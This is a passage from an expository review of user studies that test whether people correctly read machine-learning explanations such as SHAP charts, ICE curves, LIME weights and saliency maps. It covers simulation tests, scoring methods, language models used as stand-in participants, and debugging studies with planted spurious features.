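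Xuan and colleagues call an explanation *leaky* when readers need to know how it was made to tell what follows from it. They borrowed the idea from software development, where an abstraction is leaky if its users have to know the details it was supposed to hide. On this account, the fault lies partly with the chart and partly with the reader. A SHAP chart is adequate for a reader who wants to know what counted against Alex, but it becomes leaky when the same reader wants to know what Alex should do about it.

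One entry in the study's answer key is doubtful. The key lists the question about reaching a score of 50 as answerable from the ICE curves, and all nine participants answered it by adding up the effects of changes to several features. In a neural network, changing two features together can have a different effect from the sum of the separate changes, and curves that vary one feature at a time don't show this. By the standard the study applies elsewhere, adding the effects was an over-reading. The later online test avoided the problem by asking about a change to a single feature.

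The researchers then showed participants all three explanations side by side. Together these contained the answer to every question, so anyone who had only lacked information should have corrected their mistakes, but most participants didn't. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP bars seemed to give the same ranking, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another couldn't understand the SHAP bars and kept using the curves for everything.

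A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One participant was confused because the ranking of features for all applicants differed from the ranking for Alex. The chatbot had provided the right chart but hadn't explained why the chart for all applicants couldn't be used to answer the question.

### The Explanation Navigator experiment

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It identifies the user's question and checks whether the chart on the screen can answer it. If the chart can't, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. For instance, if a user looking at an ICE curve asks which features matter most, the chatbot explains that the curve varies one feature at a time and so can't rank them, and then shows the SHAP bars.

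They tested it online with 316 people, divided into six groups of 51 to 54. Three groups saw SHAP bars and three saw ICE curves. For each chart type, one group got only the chart and a short note about it, one got a restricted chatbot that explained the chart's limits without showing another chart, and one got the full chatbot. Everyone first studied two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then took a test about two new applicants without the chatbot.

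The test had ten questions, five per applicant. Four were about information in the chart, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Group | SHAP, stated information | SHAP, missing information | ICE, missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

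People who saw only a chart did no better than chance on the SHAP questions about missing information. They got 28.7% right, and choosing at random among the three or four options for each question would have got about 28%. With ICE curves they got 16.4% right, which is below chance and suggests that they were drawn to particular wrong answers, as the interview participants had been, rather than guessing. They scored this low although the introduction had told everyone that the quiz was about whether the chart gave them enough information.

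Both chatbots helped, and the full version helped significantly more than the restricted one with missing information. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a chart that does answer the question makes the limits of the first chart clearer by contrast. This fits research on correcting misconceptions, which finds that a refutation works better when it comes with an alternative explanation.

With the chatbots, people got better at telling which questions the explanation answered and which it did not. They did not simply learn to click "cannot tell". That was the right answer to six of the ten questions, so a person who chose it every time would have scored 60%, well above the overall averages of the groups that saw only a chart. But this habit would have lowered accuracy on questions about stated information, and that accuracy rose by about 12 points for SHAP with either chatbot and by 13.4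 points for ICE curves with the full chatbot.

It is less certain how far this ability extends. The instructions for the chatbot groups suggested asking whether the chart applied only to this applicant and whether improving the on-time payment rate would raise the score, and both questions closely resemble test items. The researchers had also written the unsupported inferences from the interviews into the chatbot's reference material. Participants took the test shortly after this lesson, so the results show that people can learn specific limits of a chart in a quarter of an hour, but not that they would notice a limit nobody had pointed out or remember the lesson a month later.

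The chatbot groups also spent more time on the study, about 16 minutes compared with 10. The researchers checked 100 of the chatbot's responses by hand and found that it had chosen an appropriate explanation tool in 83 of them.

The paper's overall accuracies for SHAP don't match the figures in its table. Weighting the table's figures for the two kinds of question four to six gives 44.3% for the chart alone and 71.6% for the full chatbot, but the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. One set of figures must contain a mistake. The gap between the groups is about the same in both sets, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on which is right.

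After the test, participants rated whether the explanation was easy to understand. Ratings were slightly higher with the full chatbot, but the differences were not significant for either type of chart, even though accuracy on questions about missing information had more than doubled. These results may be consistent, since people may find a chart easy to understand whether they have never noticed its limits or have just learned about them. But the researchers could not have used the ratings to tell which group had misread the chart.

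The groups did differ in how detailed they rated the explanation. People who had heard about the limits of the SHAP bars from the restricted chatbot rated it as less detailed than people who had seen only the chart, and the full chatbot reversed this. A developer who used that rating alone to choose between the bare chart and the restricted chatbot would have picked the bare chart, even though people who saw only the chart were worse at recognising its limits.

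### When the display gets in the way

The way software draws the scores can also affect whether people read the stated information correctly in the first place.

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared three common ways of drawing SHAP values. A bar chart starts every bar from the same line. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, so the bars lead from the average prediction to the actual one. A force plot packs the positive contributions together on one side of the prediction and the negative ones on the other.

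The example model predicted Boston house prices from twelve features. Across two experiments, 546 participants answered multiple-choice questions about how large each feature's impact was, whether it raised or lowered the price, and how the contributions add up. In the main design, each participant used two of the three charts, each for a different house.

Collaris and colleagues found that people did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though the quiz covered additivity, which waterfall plots are designed to emphasise. People seemed to do worse with force plots. The researchers had expected the more elaborate charts to do better, especially with experienced readers, but neither result depended on the participants' skills or experience. The researchers tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler and works as well as the waterfall plot.

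That recommendation is based on questions about what SHAP values convey. Collaris and colleagues also discuss *actionability*, which means that a small change to an important feature will change the model's output, and point out that SHAP values don't always have this property. None of the quiz's three topics covers it. A waterfall plot suggests a sequence of steps, which might make people more inclined to believe they could undo one. Adding an item like the third one about Ana would be an easy way to test this.

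Highlighted text has no axis from which to read a number, so readers have to judge importance from the strength of a colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues asked lay people how important they thought highlighted words were to a model. The answers should have depended only on the colour, which showed the importance directly, but they also depended on irrelevant properties of the words, including their length. Two words with the same attribution could therefore seem unequally important because one had more letters.

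Schuff and colleagues tried adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected distortion, and separately tried replacing them with bars. Both changes reduced the influence of some of the irrelevant properties. A follow-up study with several of the same researchers, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that how important a word seems also depends on how the words next to it are highlighted. The effect differed between left and right neighbours and depended on whether the words formed a phrase. For example, readers may well treat "not good" as a unit, even though the attribution method scored each word separately.

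These are errors about stated information, unlike most of the errors in the Navigator study, so a "cannot infer" item wouldn't detect them. Detecting them requires asking readers how important each word looks and comparing their answers with the scores that produced the colours.

### Scoring a ranking of features

Many reading tests ask people to name the most important features, and their answers can be partly right. Someone who ranks the second most important feature first has done better than someone who ranks the least important one first. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure originally used for search engine results, gives partial credit for partly right answers.

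Suppose the lender adds a third feature, years in the current job, and for one applicant SHAP ranks missed payments first, income second and years in the job third. The first feature gets a relevance of 3, the second 2 and the third 1. The usual formula divides the relevance of each feature that the reader names by a discount that grows with its position in the reader's list:

DCG = Σ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

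where i is the position. The discount is 1 for the first position, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. Dividing the result by the DCG of the perfect order gives the nDCG.

| Reader's order | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, income, years in job | 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76 | 1.00 |
| Income, missed payments, years in job | 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.39 | 0.92 |
| Years in job, income, missed payments | 1/1 + 2/1.58 + 3/2 = 3.76 | 0.79 |

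The last reader has the order backwards and still scores 0.79. A random ordering of the three features would average about 0.90, so an nDCG close to 1 can be weak evidence that a reader understood the explanation.

The measure also does not account for how far apart the attributions are. A reader who swaps missed payments and income loses the same number of marks whether the two bars are 16 and 5 points long or 16 and 15.9, although the mistake hardly matters in the second case. And because the ranking uses the absolute size of each attribution, a reader who puts missed payments first but believes they raised the score gets full marks.

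*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used nDCG in an experiment in which 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants, each described by eleven features, were creditworthy. Participants decided first alone and then again after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. Another could also open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, in a dashboard, and three more groups got the same explanations through different chatbots. Two chatbots used buttons and fixed options, and the third used a large language model and accepted any question.

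At each stage, participants named the three features that had most influenced their decision. He et al. compared these with SHAP's ranking, giving the top feature a relevance of 11 and the bottom one a relevance of 1. Eleven features leave more room for error than the example above. By the usual formula, three features picked at random would score about 0.59 on average, and the right three in reverse order would score 0.95.

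The researchers had predicted that a chatbot would help people understand the system better than the dashboard did, but found no support for this. The group with the language model scored significantly worse on nDCG than the dashboard group and both other chatbot groups. It also had the longest sessions, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group. Self-ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard group and the two simpler chatbot groups, but they were related to how inclined people were to trust automated systems in general.

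Participants reported what had driven their own decisions, not the system's, so the measure doesn't show that talking to a language model makes people worse at reading SHAP charts. A participant could read the chart perfectly, see that the system had relied mainly on the size of the loan, think this unreasonable and decide on the basis of income instead. That participant would lose marks despite understanding the explanation. Someone who never looked at the chart but happened to weigh the features as the system did would score well.

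Some participants may not have seen the SHAP ranking for a given applicant. In the button-based chatbots, for example, they could stop after any two of the five kinds of explanation. A more direct test of whether people can read the chart would show it to everyone and ask which three features influenced the system most. The same nDCG formula could score the answers. He and colleagues measured something closer to agreement with the system, which is useful to know in a study of how people use advice but doesn't show whether they can read a chart.

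### Reading an incorrect map correctly

If a fault in the lender's software swaps the labels on Ana's bars, her chart will show −16 for income and +5 for missed payments. A careful reader will report that her income counted heavily against her and that her missed payments helped. Both answers are correct on a reading test but wrong about how the model works. Ana might waste a year looking for a better-paid job when she should be paying her bills on time.

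A reader who answered every item in the Navigator test correctly would be misled by swapped labels as badly as one who got only the items about stated information right. Noticing what a chart leaves unspecified doesn't protect the reader when the error is in what the chart shows. Real attributions, such as LIME's approximations, have errors that are less obvious than swapped labels.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A person who can't tell which of Ana's bars is longer, or who reads a long bar as a prediction of what would happen if Ana changed something, isn't getting reliable information about the model from the chart, even if the chart is correct. High scores don't show whether the explanation itself is correct, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment with misplaced highlighting.

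## Predicting the model's output

In a simulation test, the researcher runs the model on an input, hides the output and asks people to predict it. The right answer is the model's output, not what the explanation suggests, so people who trust a wrong chart will do badly.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input, such as the credit score of someone with an income of 70 and two missed payments (40 + 35 − 16 = 59). In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output after a change to the input. For example, they might see that Ana scored 46 and predict her score with one fewer missed payment (46 + 8 = 54).

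Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed both tests, wanted people in counterfactual simulation to find a change to the input that would alter the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people a changed input and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to do on a large scale. Recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also defines counterfactual simulation this way.

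### The steps of the test

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four phases:

1. People study 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. This gives a baseline.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs as before.

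The counterfactual test has no separate learning phases. People see 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version, and predict the model's output for the altered version. They then do this again with explanations of the model's predictions for the original inputs. The estimated effect of the explanations is the gain in accuracy from the first round to the second.

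Hase and Bansal's claim that any gain comes from the explanations alone is too strong, because people in the forward test also see the examples a second time, and people in both tests answer the same questions twice. A group that repeated everything without explanations would show how much practice contributes. Practice would normally make explanations look more helpful than they are, so it can't easily account for a failure to find a benefit.

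Researchers score participants' predictions against the model's output, not the true label. If an image classifier fails to detect a horse in plain view, a participant who predicts "no horse" is correct.

### What a score has to beat

On 20 two-choice questions, the probability that a guesser gets 15 or more right is

(C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576

or about 2%. A score of 15 is therefore fairly good evidence that a particular person wasn't guessing, although in a group of 100 guessers about two would reach it.

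People can also do better than random guessing without knowing anything about the model. If the model classifies 76% of images correctly and people are asked whether it will classify each one correctly, someone who always answers "yes" scores 76%.

Suppose a classifier looks for cats in 100 photographs, 50 of which contain one. It finds 40 of the cats and reports a cat in 14 of the photographs without one. A balanced test would instead use equal numbers of found cats, missed cats, false alarms and correct rejections.

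| Strategy | Score on the 100 photographs | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "cat" | 54% | 50% |
| Say what is in the picture | 76% | 50% |

Hase and Bansal balanced their forward test so that the model was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half. In their counterfactual test, half of the changes to the input altered the prediction. The disadvantage of balancing the forward test is that the model is wrong far more often than in normal use, so participants who have correctly learned that it is usually right gain nothing from knowing it. Hase and Bansal therefore told participants about the balancing and checked that they had understood it. Scores on such a test also don't show how often people would predict the model correctly in everyday use.

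### How an explanation can give the answer away

A more serious problem arises if people can see an explanation of the output they have to predict. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME displays the predicted probability, so people only have to copy it. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, a person can correctly predict Ana's rejection just by reading her bars and adding them to the average of 57, which gives 46. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same inputs for the explanations and the test.

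A heatmap can reveal the model's prediction without showing any numbers. Suppose a photograph contains a cat and a dog, and the classifier has to choose one label. Grad-CAM usually draws its map for the predicted class. If the map covers the dog, the prediction is probably "dog", and a person can work this out without knowing anything about how the model recognizes dogs.

Researchers can avoid this by explaining only the examples that people learn from, or by explaining the original input and asking about an altered one. The first solution makes the test harder in a way that has little to do with the explanation, because people have to remember what they learned. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found this difficult.

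### Saliency maps for an image classifier

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could consult 12 similar training images and see whether the network had been right about them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Participants earned an extra 50 pence for each correct prediction.

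No one saw a map for the test photograph. When the network had missed an object, the map usually highlighted very little, so a nearly blank map would have revealed the answer.

People who saw maps got 60.7% right (8.5 of 14 photographs), compared with 55.1% (7.7) for the others. The difference was only just significant (p = .045). Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference. Participants were about equally confident in all conditions.

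The test contained six correct detections, four missed animals and four false alarms, but no photographs in which the network correctly found nothing. Someone who always answered that the network would detect the animal would have scored 71%, well above the group with maps. Someone who answered according to whether the animal was there would have scored 43%. This makes 50% a poor standard for judging participants' performance, though their performance is no worse than it looks, because they didn't know the mix. The comparison between the groups is sounder, because everyone saw the same 14 photographs.

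Participants mostly failed to predict the network's mistakes. They correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. Overall, they expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The group with maps correctly predicted 43.8% of the missed animals, compared with about 30% for the group without maps if the groups were equal in size. The two groups did almost equally well on correct detections, so most of the maps' benefit may have come from the missed animals. But only four photographs had missed animals, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support conclusions about each type of outcome.

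The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, 83.9% of the features named by the group with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. Noticing that a network responds to ears doesn't tell a person how much its score would fall if the ears were out of view. A map also can't easily show that the network is sensitive to contrast or lighting, since these are properties of the whole image.

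### Five kinds of explanation for text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, some of whom took part twice.

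Across both types of test combined, LIME raised users' accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point (about −9 to 11). The only other significant gain was 9.5 points on counterfactual questions, from an explanation that compared each input with a similar known case. Combining four kinds of explanation did not clearly help.

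Overall, these results give only weak support for explanations, and the positive ones are less certain than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, ten by data type and ten by test type. Two were significant at the .05 level, and chance alone would produce one on average. The wide intervals also mean the study could have missed real benefits, and Hase and Bansal urge caution for this reason.

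One film review in the study shows how LIME can fail on a counterfactual question. The model classified the review, which called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", as positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. LIME had given the original words weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a careful reader would have expected the prediction to stay the same. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right after people had seen an explanation.

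Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the combined explanation got the highest ratings for both types of data. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to answer the counterfactual question about it correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census data.

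The data are compatible with no relationship between ratings and accuracy, but also with one strong enough to make ratings quite useful. If each step on the scale corresponded to a 5-point difference in accuracy, which is near the top of both ranges, people who gave a 7 would be about 30 points more accurate than people who gave a 1. A researcher who wants to use ratings in place of a test would need much stronger evidence.

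### Later tests with heatmaps

Alqaraawi and colleagues found a small benefit from heatmaps in forward simulation. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) found almost none in a counterfactual test, reported in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They made two altered versions of a photograph by covering different parts of it, and asked which one the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Sixty engineering students answered ten such questions, each with one of three kinds of explanation.

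Students with Grad-CAM maps answered 5.3 questions correctly on average, and students with another kind of heatmap answered 5.4. Guessing would give 5. Both groups were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Students who saw a structured attention graph averaged 8.6 correct answers. This graph shows several sets of image regions and how the network's confidence drops as each region is removed.

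The graph had an advantage because it directly showed what happens when parts of the image are missing, which is what the questions were about. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph. This comes close to giving the answer away, though the students hadn't seen the exact combinations in the questions. The heatmap result fits the theoretical point that attributions don't generally show what a change to the input will do. A single map also doesn't show that a network can often recognize an object from any of several separate regions, so covering the hottest region may make little difference.

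Colin and colleagues compared several attribution methods in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Participants tried to predict image classifiers' outputs in three situations: one where the classifier had a bias, one where untrained people couldn't do the classification task themselves, and one where the aim was to understand the classifier's failures. How much the attribution maps helped varied widely between the three. This is a good reason not to generalize from a test on one set of images, and Hase and Bansal's results for LIME on tables and text suggest the same. The title's claim that prediction is necessary for understanding is debatable.

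### A test before, during and after a dialogue

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, April 2024) compared explanations given in a static report with explanations given in a chat window, where people chose questions from a list. Both offered the same information about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, including LIME scores and the effects of changing one feature.

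Participants first classified ten people by intuition, which showed how well they could do with prior knowledge alone. They then worked through ten teaching cases. In each, they made a prediction, saw the model's answer and the explanations, and predicted the outcome for a slightly altered version of the case. Finally, they predicted how the model would classify the original ten people, without seeing explanations. The researchers scored these answers with a statistical model that accounts for each case's difficulty.

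The dialogue and report groups did about equally well at the start, but the dialogue group did better at the end (p = .004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen member of the report group. The published p-value matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .007, which is still significant.

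The groups did not differ significantly on the altered cases during the learning phase, in how well they felt they understood the model, or in their confidence. So a researcher who had only asked for ratings would have missed the benefit of the dialogue. The highest-scoring participants asked especially often what would happen if one feature changed, though they rated this type of explanation among the least useful. Asking such questions may have improved their understanding, but people who were already learning well may also have been more likely to ask them.

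Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "work life balance", a random feature that the explanations always listed as least important. The researchers treated this as a sign of inattention, but it could equally be a sign that someone had misunderstood the explanations. Excluding people who misunderstood makes the remaining participants look better than typical users.

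### More detailed answers

A two-choice question records the same answer from someone who is certain and someone who is almost undecided. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, used a "balls and bins" format to capture the difference. Participants distributed balls over ten labels for a photograph according to how likely they thought each label was. The bin with the most balls counted as the person's answer, and the share of balls in the correct bin counted as their confidence in the correct label.

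In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the model's label and had to judge what was really in a blurred photograph. This was not a simulation test, but researchers could use the same format to ask what a model will predict. Zhang and colleagues argue that this format is more sensitive than multiple choice and less prone to lucky guesses.

Their data give little sign that counting balls in the correct bin is more sensitive than simple right-or-wrong scoring. With slightly blurred photographs, a heatmap they had corrected for the blur cut wrong answers to 9.5%, from 18.2% with an uncorrected map, and raised the share of balls in the correct bin from 75.4% to 82.8%. These two differences are about the same size relative to the reported margins of error, so the two measures separated the maps about equally well.

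If researchers pay people for the share of balls in the correct bin, they reward overconfidence. Someone who thinks "approve" has a 60% chance of being right expects to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by dividing the balls honestly, but 0.60 by putting them all on "approve". A quadratic penalty, which adds up the squared differences between the shares and the actual outcome, fixes this. The expected penalty is 0.48 for the honest division and 0.80 for putting everything on "approve".

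Numerical predictions provide even more information. In *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), participants learned about two related models, such as one for diabetes risk and one for heart disease risk. The explanations were weighted sums, like the credit formula. Some participants saw a separate explanation of the second model, while others saw its weights expressed as changes to the first model's weights. Two experiments, with 400 and 222 participants, used 20 cases each. For each case, participants estimated the output without seeing the weights, revised the estimate while viewing the explanation, and then saw the correct values.

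Wang and colleagues measured not only how far off an estimate was but also which model it resembled. Suppose the lender has a second model for car loans that takes off only 4 points for each missed payment. It would give Ana 58, while the original model gives her 46. If someone estimates her car-loan score at 48, the measure is

ln |48 − 46| − ln |48 − 58| = ln 2 − ln 10 = −1.6

A negative value means the estimate is closer to the wrong model, so this person has probably applied the original formula to the car loan. A right-or-wrong score would show only that the answer was wrong.

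People generally made the most accurate estimates when the second model was explained through its differences from the first. In the health application of the second experiment, however, they did about as well with a separate explanation. Helpfulness ratings differed between the explanations only in the air pollution application of the first experiment, where people rated any explanation of the second model as more helpful than none.

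Wang and colleagues scored the estimates against the output of the weighted sum, which only approximates the AI model. If the weighted sum gives 46 and the model gives 52, an estimate of 46 gets a perfect score even though it differs from the model's output by 6 points. Their main measure therefore shows whether people learned the explanation, and only indirectly whether they can predict the model's output.

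### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Simulation tests need many participants, so some researchers now give the tasks to language models. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare explanations at a scale that would be impractical with people, but states that the models don't replace human studies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gave both people and language models a two-phase test based partly on Hase and Bansal's.

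*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest check so far of whether such stand-ins give the same results as people. The researchers ran adaptations of five published studies with 14 models and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with those of the original participants. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

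Most of the studies did not test whether people could predict a model's output. The closest one taught people about blood alcohol levels with one of two kinds of explanation or none, then asked them to predict new cases. Eight of the 14 models ranked these three conditions in the same order as people had. Three conditions have six possible orders, so random rankings would match for about two of the 14 models. The agreement is good, but Kenny and colleagues had replaced the blood alcohol data with an artificial dataset because the models probably already knew the formula.

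A model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are far from human ones. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that both still read higher in the warmer of two rooms. The ranking will be correct as long as the model's errors for two explanations differ by less than the gap between the human averages. In the blood alcohol study, people got 63.6% right with one kind of explanation and 61.4% with the other, so the errors would have to differ by less than 2.2 percentage points to guarantee a correct ranking. Many comparisons between explanations involve gaps this small.

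Agreement was weaker in a study where healthcare professionals used explanations, including SHAP scores, to improve a model. The average correlation was 0.57, and two of the 14 language models had negative correlations. On a text classification task, the language models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions related findings from earlier research that simulated participants can be unrealistically accurate and that different models can respond very differently to the same instructions.

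Kenny and colleagues gave the models attribution scores as text, so the models couldn't misread bars or misjudge colours. Such a test can't reveal that people overestimate the importance of long words or read a steep curve as a sign of importance. Language models may still be useful for trying out a test before recruiting people, for example to find questions that can be answered without the explanation.

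### What a high score shows

A high score on new, balanced items shows that a person can predict the model's output on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show that the explanation helped unless people who didn't see the explanation scored lower. Even if the explanation helped, the scores don't show what rule the person is using.

Suppose every test applicant with a low income also has several missed payments, and everyone with a high income has none. A person who believes the lender looks only at income could predict every decision correctly, and so could a person who believes only missed payments matter. Counterfactual questions, such as what happens if an applicant's income rises while the missed payments stay the same, can distinguish between these two people, though neither would answer all of them correctly.

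Results on counterfactual questions also depend on which changes the researcher chooses, because a person may do well on small changes and badly on large ones. If nobody in the test earns more than 90, the researcher can't tell whether people know that the lender ignores income above that level. Changes can also produce inputs that would never occur in practice, such as some of Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews. Predicting the model's output on such inputs is a legitimate test of how well someone knows the model, but it is less relevant to a person who will only see real reviews.

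Low scores are ambiguous too. A person may have understood every explanation but forgotten the details by the time of the test, or may know which features matter but be unable to weigh them against each other. Asking people directly what the model relies on can help distinguish these cases.

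## Finding what drives a model and when it is wrong

Researchers can also ask people to find out something about the model itself, such as which part of a picture it relies on or where it makes mistakes. The researchers need to know the correct answers in advance to mark the responses, so they often build them into the model. For example, they might train a network on photographs in which every dog stands in front of a bamboo forest.

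*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two versions of this test, both of which Ribeiro and colleagues used when they introduced LIME. In one, people examine a model with a known fault, say what is wrong with its reasoning and decide whether they would trust it. In the other, people choose between two models, one with the fault and one without, that do about equally well on validation data.

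### Picture or caption?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a one-word caption written on them. The caption always named the object for one network and was always random for another. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

The researchers couldn't tell from the training data alone whether a network had learned to rely on the picture or the caption, so they approximated the ground truth by testing each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, they took this to mean that it relied more on the picture, and if its accuracy fell, that it relied more on the caption. By this standard, every network relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but networks differed in which they relied on to recognize cucumbers.

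This test can't rule out that a network uses the caption whenever there is one. A network that can recognize a cab from either the picture or the word would do well without captions, even if the word normally had more influence. The approximation is safest for the network trained with random captions, because those captions didn't help it tell the classes apart.

Fifty crowd workers then judged the networks from saliency maps. Each worker completed six tasks about one network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

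The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With about 300 judgements, the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. The chance level is also slightly uncertain, because workers could rate the picture and the caption equally. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

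Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other kind did not. The same workers used both kinds to judge the same network, so a general inability to read maps can't fully explain their errors.

The researchers ran this experiment to support their own method, TCAV, which estimates how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. TCAV scores closely matched the approximated ground truth, but the workers never saw those scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

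### Noticing that a model relies on the wrong thing

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound and others had a fault, such as relying on the background.

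With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third kind, both models had a median of 3. Most testers who saw the background-reliant model said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. Testers rejected models trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

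Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. That conclusion is too harsh for the background fault, given the two-point drop with two kinds of map. But all the testers saw maps, so we can't tell from the study how much of that drop the maps caused.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers planted spurious signals, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. These signals predicted the label in the training data but had no meaningful connection to it. The researchers told some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on such signals. The table shows median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend.

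| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the defective model. With a warning, only people who had TCAV rejected it. Requiring clear rejection is a sensible standard for safety, since a hospital might well use a model that its testers rate 3 out of 5.

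This is a demanding standard for understanding, though. People who got no warning and saw no explanations gave both models a median rating of 4, while people with maps rated the defective one a point lower. The maps may have raised some doubt without giving people enough reason to reject the model. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show much more.

### The user, the map or the model

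When people fail to find a planted signal, they may have misread the map, the map may not show what the model relies on, or the model may never have learned to use the signal. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains why people can't tell which by looking at the maps. If a map highlights the object in a photograph, people tend to conclude that the network uses the object and that the map is right, even when the network uses something else.

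Adebayo and colleagues checked the models in their 2022 study by adding the signal to images that lacked it. They counted a model as defective only if this changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with the signal. A sound model had to score below 10% for every signal and class.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the signal, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means that two images are identical. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored an average of 0.76 for the defective model and 0.73 for the sound one. The maps therefore highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the sound model, which ignored it. Someone who read the maps perfectly and rejected every model whose maps highlighted the tag would have rejected the sound model too. For the blurred background, the defective model's maps scored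 only 0.30, so people had little to notice.

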